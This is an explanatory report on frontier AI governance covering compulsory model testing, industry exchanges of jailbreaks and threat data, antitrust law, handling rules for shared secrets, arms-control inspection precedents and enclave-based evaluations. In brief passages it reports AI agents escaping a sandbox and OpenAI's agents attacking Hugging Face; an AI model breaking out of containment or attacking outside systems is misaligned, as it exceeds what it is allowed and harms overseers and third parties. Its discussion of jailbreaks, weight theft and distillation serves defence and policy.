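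If testing were compulsory, developers could not threaten to shut testers out. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Commission can already demand access to models sold in the EU. But a company that must admit testers can still respond slowly and give them the least access the law allows, whereas a willing one may lend them engineers and switch off its filters. Governments could keep the voluntary arrangements for early, detailed work and compel developers that refuse, which would also discourage refusal.

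## Information sharing between companies and the legal protection it needs

Institutes and auditors usually examine one developer at a time, but attackers can target several. Thieves who fail to copy one company's model weights may try the same method on a competitor a week later. The first company could warn the second within minutes, before a regulator had read a report.

Developers can usefully tell each other about:

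- attacks on their systems, including the accounts and network addresses the attackers used;
- attempts to steal weights, for example through a fake job applicant or a tampered software update;
- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models;
- dangerous capabilities, so that others know what to test for in models of similar strength;
- failures of safeguards, such as a flaw that let agents out of a sandbox other companies also use.

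Sometimes no single company has enough information to detect a problem. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories that used deception to gain access. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each company investigated only groups of accounts that sent it more than 100,000 suspicious requests a week, a group that sent 60,000 to each of five companies could collect 300,000 answers a week without being investigated. The companies could detect the group by comparing account details, network addresses and fingerprints of the requests.

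### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break in, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

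Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, model evaluations and plans for responding to incidents. A company that receives a competitor's collection of jailbreaks may train its model to resist them, but may not use them to win over the competitor's customers.

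The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used it to write guidance and build test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The Forum says the exchange made members' models safer, but it does not provide the number of reports, an example of a repaired flaw or an outside assessment. It is also unclear how often members report their own failures, and because nothing obliges them to, the free-rider problem remains.

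Membership is also narrow. All six companies are American, and SpaceXAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, is not a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and is exploring exchanges with governments.

Forum members avoid some subjects even among themselves. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Yet Just Security reports that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

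### Sharing centres in other industries

Banks, hospitals and power companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. American banks set up theirs in 1999, and it now has members in dozens of countries. A bank that spots a fraudulent website sends the address to the centre, whose analysts can remove the bank's name and pass the warning on. Other banks can then block the site automatically.

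The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, under the Department of Homeland Security. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among priorities in AI security, behind deterring theft and sabotage by states. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more modest plan, under which the government would issue guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence.

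An AI centre would find some warnings harder to pass on than a centre for banks would. Thousands of firms can safely receive a list of malicious addresses, but a working jailbreak becomes more dangerous with every recipient. The centre could send hospitals and banks a general warning while the few developers able to fix the model exchange the details, under handling rules everyone has accepted beforehand.

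### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide markets, whatever the reason. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

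Courts would almost certainly judge an exchange of jailbreaks under the rule of reason and would probably allow it. An agreement to pause training is riskier, because it looks like a limit on output, which courts often condemn outright. Good motives may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

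American law already offers some protection:

- A law on joint research guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat data from antitrust law. It clearly covers a malicious address. Felstead thinks it might cover some AI safety research too, while Just Security considers the current AI risks to be outside it.
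- Federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors used to describe arrangements that were unlikely to cause trouble. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Congress let the 2015 act lapse for six weeks in late 2025, and political objections were still holding up a long-term renewal in June 2026, ArcaMax reported.

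Legal protection in one country does not shield a company from competition authorities in another. If Anthropic in San Francisco shares information with Mistral in Paris, both must also comply with the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. The EU exempts some joint research, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the largest developers together would probably exceed that limit.

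### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

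Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down and so making subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down and object only to an agreement to do so.

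The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and it is not obvious that four executives made one by endorsing an idea in public. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act. Altman's remark helps the subscribers a little because it concerns work that would go ahead without the government. The suit may make company lawyers slower to approve an engineer's call to a competitor, even though it does not concern warnings about attacks or jailbreaks.

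The waiver found little support among officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

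Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly want to set up a private standards authority modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is private too, but a federal agency approves its rules, and that supervision gives it much of its protection from antitrust claims. An AI authority without a supervising agency could not count on the same protection.

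### Guidance or an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because the question was about slowing down, their answers are weaker evidence on whether companies need protection to exchange warnings.

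Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Reviews could be faster, since in March 2020 the American antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days.

A more serious weakness is that federal guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Subscribers brought the September suit, and a letter from the Justice Department could not have stopped them. In cybersecurity, the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not block the sharing of threat data, but companies remained unsure, and Congress passed the exemption the next year. An article in Just Security uses this history to argue for a similar law on AI. People who worked on the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, wrote the article, but the point about private lawsuits holds regardless.

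Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would let companies exchange information about risks such as model theft, help with weapons and loss of control. It would also let them agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. A company facing an antitrust suit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information would stay illegal.

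Those conditions could leave companies unsure whether the protection covers sharing information about distillation, the problem the sponsors most want to solve. Stopping distillation protects national security, but it also protects a developer's income, and a court might consider that commercial purpose substantial. If several developers agreed to cut off the same suspicious customer, the agreement could also look like a boycott. They would be safer sharing the evidence and then deciding separately whom to block.

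The bill would be more convincing if it treated warnings and delays separately. Engineers need to send warnings at short notice, and the 2015 act offers a tested way to protect them. Agreements to delay a model are rarer and can do customers more harm, so the government could approve them one at a time.

### Liability, trade secrets, public records and exports

Even with an antitrust exemption, a company's warning could still be used as evidence against it. The 2015 act bars lawsuits over sharing cyber threat data, but not over the failure the data reveal. If the imagined Californian company told competitors in October that its biological filters had a gap, a victim's lawyers could ask a court for the message.

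American hospitals have better protection. Under a 2005 law, reports they prepare for approved patient safety organisations are generally privileged, while the original medical records remain available to injured patients. A similar law for AI could protect engineers' analysis while leaving the logs available to the courts. This protection would probably not apply outside the United States. New EU liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, let courts order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and a European judge would not have to respect an American privilege.

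Trade-secret protection works across borders more easily because the United States, the EU and China all protect a secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Disclosing the secret under a confidentiality agreement normally counts as such a step. If a recipient makes the secret public, the owner may win compensation in court, but the information will no longer be secret. A recipient that studies a competitor's defence and later builds something similar may be accused of theft, so its engineers should record where their ideas came from.

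Once a government joins the exchange, public-records laws could require it to disclose what companies share. US agencies may withhold confidential business information, and the 2015 act adds a firm exemption for cyber threat data that companies provide under it. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its own records law. The July bill would protect only the notices about planned delays. If the US government passed a company's warning to the British government or the EU, the recipient's records law would apply there, and both British and EU rules allow the public interest to outweigh a company's commercial interests.

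Export controls can make it an offence to send an ordinary email. Under American rules, sending controlled technical data abroad is an export, and so is showing it to most foreign citizens inside the United States, where AI companies employ many of them. Published information is generally exempt, so a developer might be free to publish a finding but need a licence to send it confidentially to one specialist in London. The rules can also change quickly. Just Security notes that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026.

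Some protection exists for sharing information about ordinary software flaws. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member export-control group, agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from its controls on hacking technology. Its members did not design the exemption for information about a model's biological abilities, and China does not belong to the group.

### What a shield could hide

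Technical cooperation can make products worse. Between 2009 and 2014, German carmakers met to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had also agreed not to clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. AI developers who met to discuss safeguards could similarly agree on a weak standard that none would exceed, and customers would see only that every developer met it.

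Data exchanges can also help companies collude. The US government accused Agri Stats, which collected figures from meat producers, of helping them raise prices and cut output, according to the American Action Forum. Developers would have little reason to include prices, release dates or computing budgets in a warning about a jailbreak. Leaving these out would remove much of the risk of collusion with almost no loss of safety.

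The July bill's burden of proof would discourage abuse only if somebody suspected it and went to court. The required notices would help the Justice Department, which could also seek an injunction if an agreement seemed likely to increase the risks overall. But the bill requires the government to withhold the notices from the public, so subscribers could see four companies postpone their next models without learning that the companies had agreed to do so. A short public notice naming the parties, the general risk and the length of the delay would reveal little to attackers.

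Supporters argue that legal protection would lead companies to disclose more. Senator Banks's office (2026) quotes Sunny Gandhi, co-executive director of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". That may be true of what companies tell one another, but the Frontier Model Forum also wants to ensure that taking part in an exchange does not trigger a duty to report to regulators. It fears, with some reason, that companies would otherwise share less. The danger is that six developers could learn of a common fault without telling hospitals or governments.

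The law could provide that telling a competitor about a fault neither creates nor removes a duty to report it to a regulator. For faults below the reporting threshold, developers could follow a custom from software security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If nobody can fully fix a jailbreak, developers could still disclose which models it affects and withhold the wording that triggers it.

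## Rules for classifying and handling shared information

Legal protection makes it less risky for a company to send a warning, but it doesn't stop the recipient from leaking it. Institutions that exchange sensitive information need a way to decide what to share, and handling rules that govern who may see, store, use or forward it.

### Deciding what to share

Thurnherr proposed a procedure for the British and American AI safety institutes, which have to decide what to give the other members of the international network. It starts from information that would be useful to share and asks two questions:

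1. Does the item contain sensitive proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models, or increase risks to national security, for instance through misuse?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the network by default. If either is yes, it withholds the item from the network for now but may give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. Thurnherr calls these tiers "No Brainers", "High Trust" and "Gray Area".

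Applied to five items that the British institute might hold, the procedure works roughly like this:

| Item | Proprietary? | Harmful if leaked? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard for which models to test and how | no | no | share |
| A forecast of what next year's models will be able to do | no | unclear: it could show criminals which models are worth stealing | case by case |
| A complete test method, with the requests that bring out dangerous help | unclear | unclear: it helps other testers, but also anyone seeking that help | case by case |
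| The result of the biological test in August, before the model's release | yes | yes | withhold |
| A detailed report on how thieves copied the model's weights | probably | yes: it shows where the company is vulnerable | withhold |

The first decision on an item can be revised. The August result becomes less sensitive after the model's release, and a less detailed report on the theft might be safe to share.

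This scheme is the work of one author, Thurnherr, who expects it to need frequent revision. Her categories are broad, and some of the answers depend on circumstances. For example, if the institutes could compel companies to hand over information, they would have less reason to worry about losing the companies' trust.

The scheme also has no step for weighing how much sharing would help. If the thieves used a flaw in software that every developer runs, the procedure would keep the report from the network while other companies remained exposed. An institute can avoid this by splitting the report before asking the two questions, so that everyone gets the name of the software and the fix the same day.

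### Labels that travel with the information

Cybersecurity teams use short labels to tell recipients how widely they may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, sets out the current version of these labels in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* standard.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| RED | only the individual recipients | a call about an attack still in progress |
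| AMBER+STRICT | people in the recipient's organisation who need to know | how thieves got into a company's network |
| AMBER | the same people, and clients who need to know | a jailbreak that affects the clients' systems |
| GREEN | the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | network addresses that attackers use |
| CLEAR | everyone | news that a repair is available |

Suppose the imagined Californian company sends Britain's AI Security Institute a warning about a jailbreak and labels it AMBER. The institute could warn British hospitals that need to know, because the "clients" of a team with national responsibilities include the organisations it serves. Under the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, the institute should relabel the hospitals' copies AMBER+STRICT so that the hospitals don't forward them. The institute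 would have to ask the company before sending the warning to the health ministry in Nairobi.

Small differences in definition affect who receives a warning. CISA counts only organisations that have a legal agreement with it as clients, so an AMBER warning might reach fewer hospitals in the United States than in Britain. A GREEN warning might instead spread too widely. Unless the sender defines the community, recipients may assume that it means everyone who works in cyber defence, which is far too many people to share a working jailbreak with. Senders can prevent both misunderstandings by adding a line that names the permitted recipients.

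The labels are not legally binding, do not override freedom of information laws, and do not require encryption. Recipients obey them mainly because they want to keep receiving warnings. That is a good reason for security teams that deal with each other every week, but a weaker one for a government that has just obtained a single very valuable secret and expects nothing more from the sender.

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label permits must get the source's permission. This rule, called originator control, encourages companies to share because they keep some control over where their information goes. It also slows sharing when a document draws on many sources. Suppose a joint report uses material from ten institutes, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering a permission request within a week. The chance that all ten answer in time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For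 emergencies, institutes could agree in advance that any government whose systems are under attack may see the relevant part. CISA similarly suggests standing agreements that name further recipients.

### Rules for staff and files

International inspectorates need stricter rules because they collect secrets from states that distrust one another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 members at the end of 2024. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three classification levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. The member that supplies information chooses the level, and the organisation may not lower it without the member's written consent.

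The policy and the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* cover most of what happens to a file afterwards:

- Need to know: staff see a file only if their duties require it, whatever their rank. The level of secrecy determines how they must protect the file, but does not by itself determine who may read it.
- Limits on use: members may use what they receive only in connection with the convention.
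- Access logs: the organisation records each time an employee opens confidential material, and keeps the record.
- Staff clearance: a member gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives access to confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run until five years after they leave.
- Identities: where possible, staff file information about a factory under a code, much as aviation analysts remove names from reports.
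- Deletion: inspectors may not keep material that turns out to have nothing to do with the convention.
- Penalties: the director-general can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them.

The penalties would do little to reassure AI developers. The OPCW is not liable for its employees' leaks. Under the same rule, a company that lost a training method worth billions could receive no compensation, even if the employee who leaked it were fired. An AI inspectorate might need insurance or a compensation fund.

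Vetting is also harder for an international body than for a company. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked adapting government background checks for private-sector staff with access to sensitive AI systems tenth among the most cost-effective security measures. A government can do this for companies on its territory, but a Chinese background check on an inspector would not reassure the US government, or vice versa.

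The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, partly avoids the problem of protecting sensitive information by collecting less of it. A state can ask inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on the state's premises, so the agency never holds a copy. States can also refuse particular inspectors, which lets them keep out suspected spies, but they can abuse this right. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group for the country, which weakened inspections without formally ending them.

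The IAEA's written reports are harder to protect. Journalists often obtain its confidential reports on Iran within hours of the agency sending them to member governments. An AI inspectorate should expect its general reports to leak too, and leave out anything that would do serious harm if made public.

### Managed access at a chemical factory

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for surprise inspections, a host that shields sensitive items through managed access must still answer the inspectors' question in some other way (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

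Suppose one OPCW member suspects another of making a nerve agent in an undeclared pesticide factory with 40 buildings, and asks the OPCW to inspect it. The inspection team may not include citizens of either country, but the accusing state may send an observer.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | the host learns which site the team will visit |
| Within 12 hours of landing | the host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
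| Within 24 hours | the host accepts the proposed boundary or suggests another that includes the whole area |
| Within 36 hours | the team reaches the boundary and begins monitoring the exits |
| Within 108 hours | the team gets access to the site |
| Up to 84 hours after that | inspection, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Before the team enters, the host tells it that building 7 contains a secret production process. The host may clear papers from desks, log off computers and cover equipment. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. The inspectors might wipe a drain in building 7 and learn that it holds no trace of a nerve agent, without learning what the factory makes there.

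The host can still refuse to uncover a particular tank. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that the tank has nothing to do with the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. If it offers nothing, the inspectors cannot force the host to show them anything, but they must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, and other members can draw their own conclusions from that.

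The host may also let the team inspect only some of the buildings, which the team chooses. If inspectors pick 10 of the 40 at random and one building contains the forbidden work, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the work is spread over three buildings, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to 59%. A good tip about where to look would improve these odds.

Afterwards, the host reviews the draft report and may ask the OPCW's staff to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The staff decide whether to agree. The host therefore has less power than Anthropic had over METR's assessment, where Anthropic decided what to redact.

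Nobody has tested these rules against a real suspect. According to the OPCW (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. The organisation carried out 200 routine inspections of industrial sites that year, which is good evidence that companies can tolerate inspections but little evidence about whether managed access would expose a determined cheat.

The timetable would be too slow for AI. Chemical residues can survive for days, but a host could send a one-terabyte file of model weights out of a data centre in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The convention's exit monitoring is designed for vehicles and would not detect the transfer. Managed access to a data centre would therefore depend on records that were made before the inspection and that the host could not alter. Cryptographic methods might let inspectors check these records without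 reading them in full.

### How inspections in Iraq served American intelligence

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. It depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. The United States used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces in two operations.

UNSCOM's leaders knew of the first, called Shake the Tree. According to the journalist Gellman, it used commercial scanners to intercept the radio messages Iraq sent to direct its efforts to hide weapons. The messages were useful to the inspectors, but they also revealed information about Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States monitored his inner circle's coded radio traffic on and off for nearly three years, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Arms Control Today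 recounts that when the story broke in January 1999, newspapers reported that the information had also helped the United States choose targets for its bombing of Iraq the month before.

The second operation used UNSCOM's remote cameras at Iraqi sites as cover. It ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to forbidden weapons, according to a March 1999 Washington Post report described in Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM head Richard Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing about it. American officials would not comment directly.

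Iraq had already barred the inspectors after the bombing in December 1998, but the revelations made inspections harder to restart by showing that one of Iraq's complaints was true. Arms Control Today suggested that they might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body in December 1999, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. For almost four years, governments had to judge Iraq's weapons programmes without inspectors there, and many badly overestimated them before the invasion of 2003.

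A secrecy agreement would have done little to stop the second operation, because UNSCOM did not know that anyone was collecting the information. UNSCOM's successor paid its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for it. An AI inspectorate could add a rule about equipment. If inspectors brought American testing software into a Chinese data centre, China would reasonably fear that it copied more than it reported. Both sides should be able to examine the software beforehand, and the inspectorate should own it.

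Outsiders can also steal information held by an inspectorate. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts after breaking into an old IAEA server. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers who had equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network in a hotel car park beside its headquarters. The OPCW reports that sophisticated attacks aimed at its staff continued in 2024.

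Carelessness may be easier to reduce. Members made 10 recorded errors in handling the OPCW's confidential information in 2024, down from 25 in 2023. The OPCW links the fall to training for national officials. Some of the fall could also be because a smaller share of errors came to light, but training is cheap enough for an AI network to try anyway.

### What the European Union may pass on

The EU AI Act binds everyone who helps apply it to confidentiality, including outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to test a model. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

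The Commission has breached an informant's confidentiality before. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission that his employer was breaking competition law. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams on suspicion of economic espionage, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half of the damage, because it found he had been careless too. An engineer who reports a danger at an AI company today has stronger legal protection, but a regulator can still reveal a document's author by showing it to the employer.

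Information can be shared with a regulator outside the EU only if the exchange is necessary, it respects international and trade agreements, and the regulator has a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state that guarantees adequate protection. These conditions could exclude some of the bodies best able to use the information. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but do not regulate them, so it is unclear whether they count as regulatory authorities, even if their governments sign an arrangement. Kenya would probably need to show that its officials could store the information securely.

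The Act's duty of confidentiality does not affect authorities' existing powers to issue warnings or cooperate across borders, so warnings are easier to share than documents. If the AI Office found that a model's safeguards failed in Swahili, it could probably tell Kenya's government in general terms, but not send the test records. It could also ask developers for permission to share more. A company whose model Kenyan hospitals use might agree to share a result with the ministry, particularly if the Office asked before the test, when neither side knew the result.

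### When too much stays secret

Officials have good reason to classify information at a higher level than necessary, because a leak can end a career, while people rarely lose their jobs for withholding something harmless. In 2004 Thomas Kean, who chaired the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, estimated that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. This was only his impression, but the commission also found that agencies' reluctance to share information had made the attacks harder to prevent.

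The OPCW's rules also favour secrecy. If a member does not say how long its information should stay classified, the OPCW assumes the period is unlimited. Only 13.8% of the documents it receives through its secure electronic exchange are unclassified, according to the OPCW (2026). This doesn't show that the rest are over-classified, since members have most reason to use a secure system for sensitive documents.

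The OPCW still keeps one secret that clearly no longer serves its purpose. Eight countries declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, but its reports name only seven because the eighth has asked it to treat its name as highly protected. *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (Forman and Kelle, 2022) openly lists South Korea among the possessors. The secrecy does little harm because the country has destroyed its stockpile. In AI, a similar rule could stop an institute from naming a dangerous model long after specialists had identified it, while a hospital that didn't know kept using it.

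Summaries are the quickest remedy. The OPCW can also mark each paragraph separately or put the secrets in an annex, which makes the rest easier to share. It reports that in 2025 it twice sent redacted versions of members' declarations to 35 countries. Whoever writes a summary may leave out awkward facts as well as secret ones. An outsider with access to the full text could check the summary against it and certify that the summary is fair.

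Time limits help with information that becomes less sensitive over time. American officials who classify a document normally set a date or event for its release, and the default is ten years. That is far too long for AI test results, which may be obsolete within months. An institute could release a result when the model goes on sale, and details of a jailbreak when the developer has fixed it. Everything else could become public after a year unless the source gives a reason to extend the limit. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon need an exception, because they stay dangerous after the model is obsolete.

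Some disputes would still need an independent reviewer. In the United States, a panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals from people who want documents declassified, and it has released at least part of most of the documents it has reviewed. This shows that a second opinion often changes the result, but not that most secrets are unnecessary, since people probably appeal mainly when they suspect that secrecy is unjustified.

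A panel for AI should have different powers over different documents, because companies would share less voluntarily if it could publish what they shared. It could decide on documents that governments wrote and on filings that the law requires, and only make recommendations about the rest. A report on the stolen model might start as AMBER+STRICT, become GREEN when the company has repaired the flaw, and become CLEAR 90 days later. If the company wanted more time, it would have to explain why to the panel.

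## Technical methods for sharing findings without revealing the underlying data

Handling rules protect a secret only while everyone who holds it obeys them. A recipient who never gets the secret cannot leak it, and often needs only an answer, such as whether a model passed a test or how many incidents three companies had in total. Several techniques can supply such an answer along with evidence that it is correct. One of them, the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physicists have applied the idea to nuclear warheads, which is the easiest case to follow.

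### A warhead test that records no secrets

A treaty might require a state to dismantle 500 warheads. Inspectors must confirm that each object is a real warhead, but the host cannot let them learn its design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that takes a full measurement but displays only a green or red light. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device, while the host worries that the device stores its measurements. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* and a 2014 Nature paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that largely avoids such devices.

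The inspectors send neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors. Each detector contains a gel in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the pattern of counts would form a picture of the warhead, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host puts bubbles into the detectors beforehand. If a genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles to one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. If another detector sits behind a denser part and gains only 120, the host preloads 880. A genuine warhead brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape.

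If the host submits a dummy that lets through 450 neutrons instead of 300, the first detector reads 1,150 instead of 1,000. The host could hide the difference by preloading only 550. To catch this, the inspectors also need a reference warhead that they accept as genuine. The host prepares two sets of detectors out of the inspectors' sight, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.

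| Preload | Total behind the real warhead | Total behind the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (honest) | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 550 (rigged) | 850 | 1,000 |

If the host rigs one set, there is a 50% chance that it will be placed behind the dummy, where the cheat works. Otherwise both totals are wrong. If the host rigs both sets, the reference fails every time. After five rounds, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, though Glaser (2015) gives it as 95%. Uneven totals caused by cheating also reveal part of the design that the host wants to keep secret.

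A count that averages 1,000 typically varies randomly by about 32, its square root, so 1,150 would stand out but 1,020 would not. Glaser's simulations used totals of 5,000, which reduces the variation from about 3% to 1.4%. The host's preloads have to vary in the same random way. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles each time, the total would vary by only about 17, the square root of the remaining 300, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out the secret number from the spread.

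The experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) used steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Its detectors contained no electronics, which the host could have tampered with or the inspectors could have used to spy. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the method in practice needs a steady neutron source, and bubbles formed during the measurement must be indistinguishable from those preloaded in the detectors.

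An ideal test would pass every real warhead, fail every fake and reveal only the verdict, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). The same paper warns that comparing warheads with a reference works only if the reference is authentic. If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, identical dummies will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a missile in service and keeping it under seal between visits.

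### Testing a model inside an enclave

Tests of AI models can involve secrets on both sides. The developer will not hand over the weights, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the developer's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of test data leaking into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read, lets the two sides run the test without showing each other the weights or the questions.

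Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute wants to put 500 private questions about biological weapons to the Californian company's model before its release. The test could go like this:

1. The company commits to its model by giving the institute a hash (a file fingerprint) of the weights, so it cannot quietly substitute another model later.
2. One side rents a computer with an enclave. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end.
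3. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. It signs with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Both sides check the attestation. The company then sends the weights and the institute sends the questions, each over an encrypted connection. The software confirms that the weights match the hash.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
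6. If the model refuses 493 of the 500 requests, the enclave sends out the score, 98.6%, and shuts down.

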